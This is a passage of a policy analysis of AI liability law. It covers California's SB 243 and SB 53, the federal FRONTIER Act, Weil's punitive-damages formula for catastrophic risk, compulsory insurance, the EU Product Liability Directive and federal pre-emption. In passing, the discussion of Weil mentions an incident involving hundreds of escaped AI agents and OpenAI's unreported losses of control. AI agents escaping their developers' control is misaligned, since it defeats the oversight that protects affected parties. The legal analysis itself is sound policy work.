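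Goldberg and Hansen's own evidence suggests a compromise in which only people who have been harmed can sue. They credit a 1995 law with largely ending abusive securities suits by requiring plaintiffs to identify the misleading statement and show an actual loss. SB 243 similarly requires the plaintiff to have suffered an injury, although courts will have to decide how serious it must be. This limit avoids the worst of the hotel suits, but it still leaves near misses to public enforcers.

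The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let both injured people and attorneys general sue developers. It would settle whether a chatbot is a product, a question that has taken up much of the early litigation.

### Damages and lawyers' fees

SB 243 gives a successful plaintiff either the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If courts count every missed reminder as a violation, a teenager who chats for six hours a day and should have received two reminders each day could claim $730,000 after a year. Illinois had this problem with fingerprint scans until it amended its biometric law. Legislators could avoid it by setting the sum per person rather than per violation.

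A better statute would also make the amount an operator owes depend on what it did. An operator that had no crisis procedure could owe more than one whose procedure failed once. If the amount is fixed, an operator that has already broken the law has little reason to limit the damage.

SB 243 also makes the operator pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees. Without that rule, few lawyers would take a $1,000 claim. SB 53 offers legal fees only to employees who win a retaliation suit.

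Fee awards have an advantage over contingency fees when a suit aims to change a product, because a lawyer who wins an order requiring a crisis procedure can be paid even though there is no money to share. But if the judge bases the award on hours worked, the lawyer has the same reason to delay that Coffee described.

### Screening suits before they go ahead

An agency could review suits before they proceed, much as the Justice Department does with whistleblowers' fraud claims. California labor law has a weaker version. A worker who wants to sue for penalties on the state's behalf must first notify a state agency and wait about two months, and most of the money goes to the state. SB 243 has no such step. Adding one could stop some trivial suits, but the state agency has investigated very few of the labor notices it receives. Without enough staff, screening delays all plaintiffs without filtering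 out the trivial suits.

Ball proposes screening developers rather than suits. The government would authorize private bodies to certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect a developer from injury and property suits over its customers' misuse of its models. The developer could still face civil rights and consumer protection claims. Several certifiers could compete, each with its own methods, and the government would supervise them to keep them from competing by lowering their standards.

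This could work well when a stranger uses a developer's model to commit fraud, since the developer has limited control over the fraudster and a jury may be tempted to blame whoever has money. It would also encourage precautions before anyone is hurt. But the certificate's value depends on what counts as misuse. OpenAI described Adam Raine's conversations about suicide as misuse, while his parents say that ChatGPT behaved as designed. If the protection covered such cases, a certified company could avoid a trial that would reveal its own decisions.

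Competition among certifiers is also a risk. Developers would choose their certifier and probably pay it, so a strict certifier could lose business to a lenient one unless the government noticed the leniency. To notice it, the government would need much of the expertise that the plan is meant to let it do without.

### Rewarding people who report problems

Employees see dangers that no plaintiff or inspector can. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate when staff responsible for assessing the gravest risks report those risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover more workers and let those who lose their jobs for reporting recover double their lost pay. Neither offers whistleblowers a reward. The False Claims Act shows that a share of the recovery can attract many whistleblowers, but only when the recovery is large.

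A 20% reward under SB 53 would be worth at most $200,000 per violation. Many engineers at frontier developers would lose more than that in shares by leaving. To outweigh that loss, a reward would have to come from much larger penalties or from a fund that pays according to how serious the danger is. The fund would also cover near misses that broke no rule, although someone would have to judge what each warning was worth.

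Congress has considered larger penalties. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would let a cabinet secretary restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $10 million per violation per day. An employee who received 20% of the penalty for a 30-day violation could collect up to $60 million. That might tempt them to stay silent while the penalty grew, so the reward should shrink if the employee delays. But the bill currently gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

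### Settlements the public can read

A 1990 Florida law restricts court orders and agreements that conceal a public hazard, meaning a product or other thing that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. A similar rule for AI developers could require parties to publish the facts about a danger and any promised changes, while keeping the settlement amount and the victim's private conversations confidential. Under such a rule, the families who settled with Character Technologies and Google in January could have protected their children's privacy without hiding any promised changes from other parents.

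Companies could no longer pay plaintiffs to stay silent about the danger, so some plaintiffs might receive less and some cases would go to trial instead of settling. Those drawbacks seem worth accepting where a product is still in use. The rule would do less good if it covered only lawsuits. PolicyRisk (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act would exempt outside assessors' reports from public records requests and would give licensed assessors broad immunity from suits, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. A careless assessment might therefore stay hidden, and nobody could sue over it.

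### Punitive damages for disasters that haven't happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks while they can still pay. When a model causes a small, compensable injury in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Weil would not require proof that the developer acted maliciously or recklessly.

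In its simplest form, the award is

D = qU / p

Here *q* is the chance of a catastrophe, *U* is the harm beyond what the developer could pay, and *p* is the chance of the smaller injury that leads to a suit. Dividing by *p* makes the developer's average punitive payment equal the expected harm it would otherwise not pay for. Weil also adjusts awards for how closely the two risks are linked, so that developers pay the most for failures whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

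In the earlier example, the company could pay only $10 billion of a $100 billion disaster, so *U* is $90 billion. If a smaller injury of the same kind is ten times as likely as the disaster, the award is $9 billion. If the company takes no care, it now expects to pay $1,000 million a year. With $50 million of care its total cost is $450 million, and with $200 million it is $400 million. These totals equal the costs to society, so the company chooses the higher level of care.

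The result depends on how much more likely the smaller injury is than the disaster. If it were only five times as likely, the award would have to be $18 billion, which the company doesn't have. The method can't work if no smaller injury comes before the disaster as a warning.

Weil's proposal directly addresses private suits' failure to deal with near misses. Hugging Face had little reason to sue OpenAI over its own modest loss, but it would have had a strong reason if the award had reflected the harm that hundreds of escaped agents could have done elsewhere. But it might then have settled for a fraction of the award and kept the records private. A developer facing a multibillion-dollar award for each small failure would also have far more reason to hide its failures. Even without such a rule, OpenAI left most of its losses of control out of its public disclosures.

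Courts would struggle to estimate *q*. One expert might put the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, and the resulting awards would differ a thousandfold. Regulators have to make similar guesses, but they can set one standard for the whole industry and revise it, while each jury would have to start over.

The US Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful, and in 2007 that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. A $9 billion award on top of a $10 million loss would be 900 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes considered harm that could have happened, and courts might be more likely to uphold an award based on a formula in a statute than one decided by a jury. Even so, Weil's proposal would require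 American courts to substantially change how they treat punitive damages.

Ball doubts that liability is enough to govern AI during the transition to much more capable systems, though he doesn't dismiss it. He says developers change their models almost weekly, and he expects the problems of controlling them to be solved piecemeal and never perfectly. If so, a verdict about what was reasonable three years ago may offer little guidance on a system built differently. Weil's award depends less on such a verdict because it charges for the risk itself, but this makes the estimate of that risk far more important.

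### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to insure against the harm they could cause. In the example, suppose the company must buy coverage for the full $100 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected harm. If the company spent $50 million on care, its premium would be $400 million, for a total of $450 million. If it spent $200 million on care, its premium would be $200 million, for a total of $400 million. The company would choose the safer option because it costs less, and no disaster or lawsuit would have to happen first.

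The calculation assumes the insurer can tell how careful the company is. If it can't, and charges the same premium either way, taking care no longer saves the company money. The company will then spend nothing on care, which is worse than the $50 million it would have spent without insurance.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think this is a serious danger. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they draw on the history of insurance against hacking, which many people expected to improve companies' security. Insurers struggled to learn which precautions reduced losses, because attacks changed quickly and reliable data was scarce. AI insurers would have even less data, and the risks may change with each model.

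Insurance can also direct money toward managing lawsuits instead of preventing harm. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found in earlier research that lawyers often take charge after a hacking incident and discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because a report might help plaintiffs. The company and its insurer may save money, but they learn less from the incident. Compulsory insurance for AI developers could have the same effect unless developers also had to report incidents to the government.

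Losses may also be too large for insurers to cover, as Anthropic's warning to investors about the limits of the insurance industry suggests. Nuclear power offers a partial model. American operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. But Congress also capped the industry's liability at that total, and insurance was never expected to keep the plants safe on its own, since a nuclear regulator inspects every plant.

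A smaller insurance requirement could still help. If every developer had to carry $5 billion of insurance, victims of a moderately large accident could collect from a young company, and insurers might at least refuse to cover developers that would not let anyone examine their tests. The requirement would do little for harms beyond that sum.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into their own laws by then. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that American courts have not settled. A company can be liable for a defect even if it was careful, and it remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

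The directive gives European claimants some of the access to evidence that Americans get through discovery. A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives companies a strong incentive to cooperate, although a company may still refuse if disclosing its files would hurt it more than losing the case.

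Courts will also presume a defect if a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the company must then disprove it. This could help a family that can show what a chatbot wrote but not why the model wrote it. This rule changes the law most in countries where judges normally require near certainty, a much stricter standard than the American one.

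The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It leaves out discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to prove claims in suits over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

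The effect on developers will depend on whether anyone pays for the cases. The directive provides no punitive damages or fixed sums, and losing claimants in most of Europe must pay part of the other side's costs. Consumer groups can bring collective claims under a separate EU law. Few individuals will risk the expense, so these groups will probably determine how much pressure developers face.

The directive ties liability to safety rules, which follows Shavell's advice more closely than most American law does. A regulator can set a minimum standard, and a person hurt by a violation can rely on that standard instead of proving the defect independently. A developer that obeys every rule can still be liable if its product was unsafe.

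### Federal limits on state law

In the United States, these choices depend partly on pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Most private suits against AI developers over injuries and privacy rest on state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation.

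Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can erase state laws. Technology companies want a single national rulebook, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that they have lost fights over pre-emption in the Senate and in Connecticut. Their complaint has some force where state laws conflict, but less against injury suits, since companies that sell cars or medicines nationwide have long faced juries in every state.

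Congress has moved slowly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They then introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, no AI bill had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

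The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, protections for minors, and rules for businesses and people who use AI, so most of the suits over chatbots, books and private data could continue. States would have much less room to create new developer duties like those in SB 53, whether or not private parties could sue to enforce them. ARI objects that the bill's replacement for such state rules, a market of private assessors, would take years to develop.

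Even a clause preserving ordinary injury law may not protect every suit. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a car without an airbag, although the federal safety statute expressly preserved such claims, because a verdict would have conflicted with the government's plan to phase in airbags. In 2008 it barred many suits over federally approved medical devices, reasoning that a jury's verdict imposes a requirement just as a regulation does. An AI developer that had passed a federal assessment could argue that a jury may not require more testing.

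The standard in Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* would invite that argument. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A California jury applying the risk-benefit test for design defects considers much the same question and could reach a different answer.

In November, Trahan, a Democrat whose party will control the House from January, proposed a different approach called floor pre-emption. State laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. This is closer to Shavell's combination of a regulatory minimum with liability above it. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state law that let injured users sue but required no audits would be stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another.
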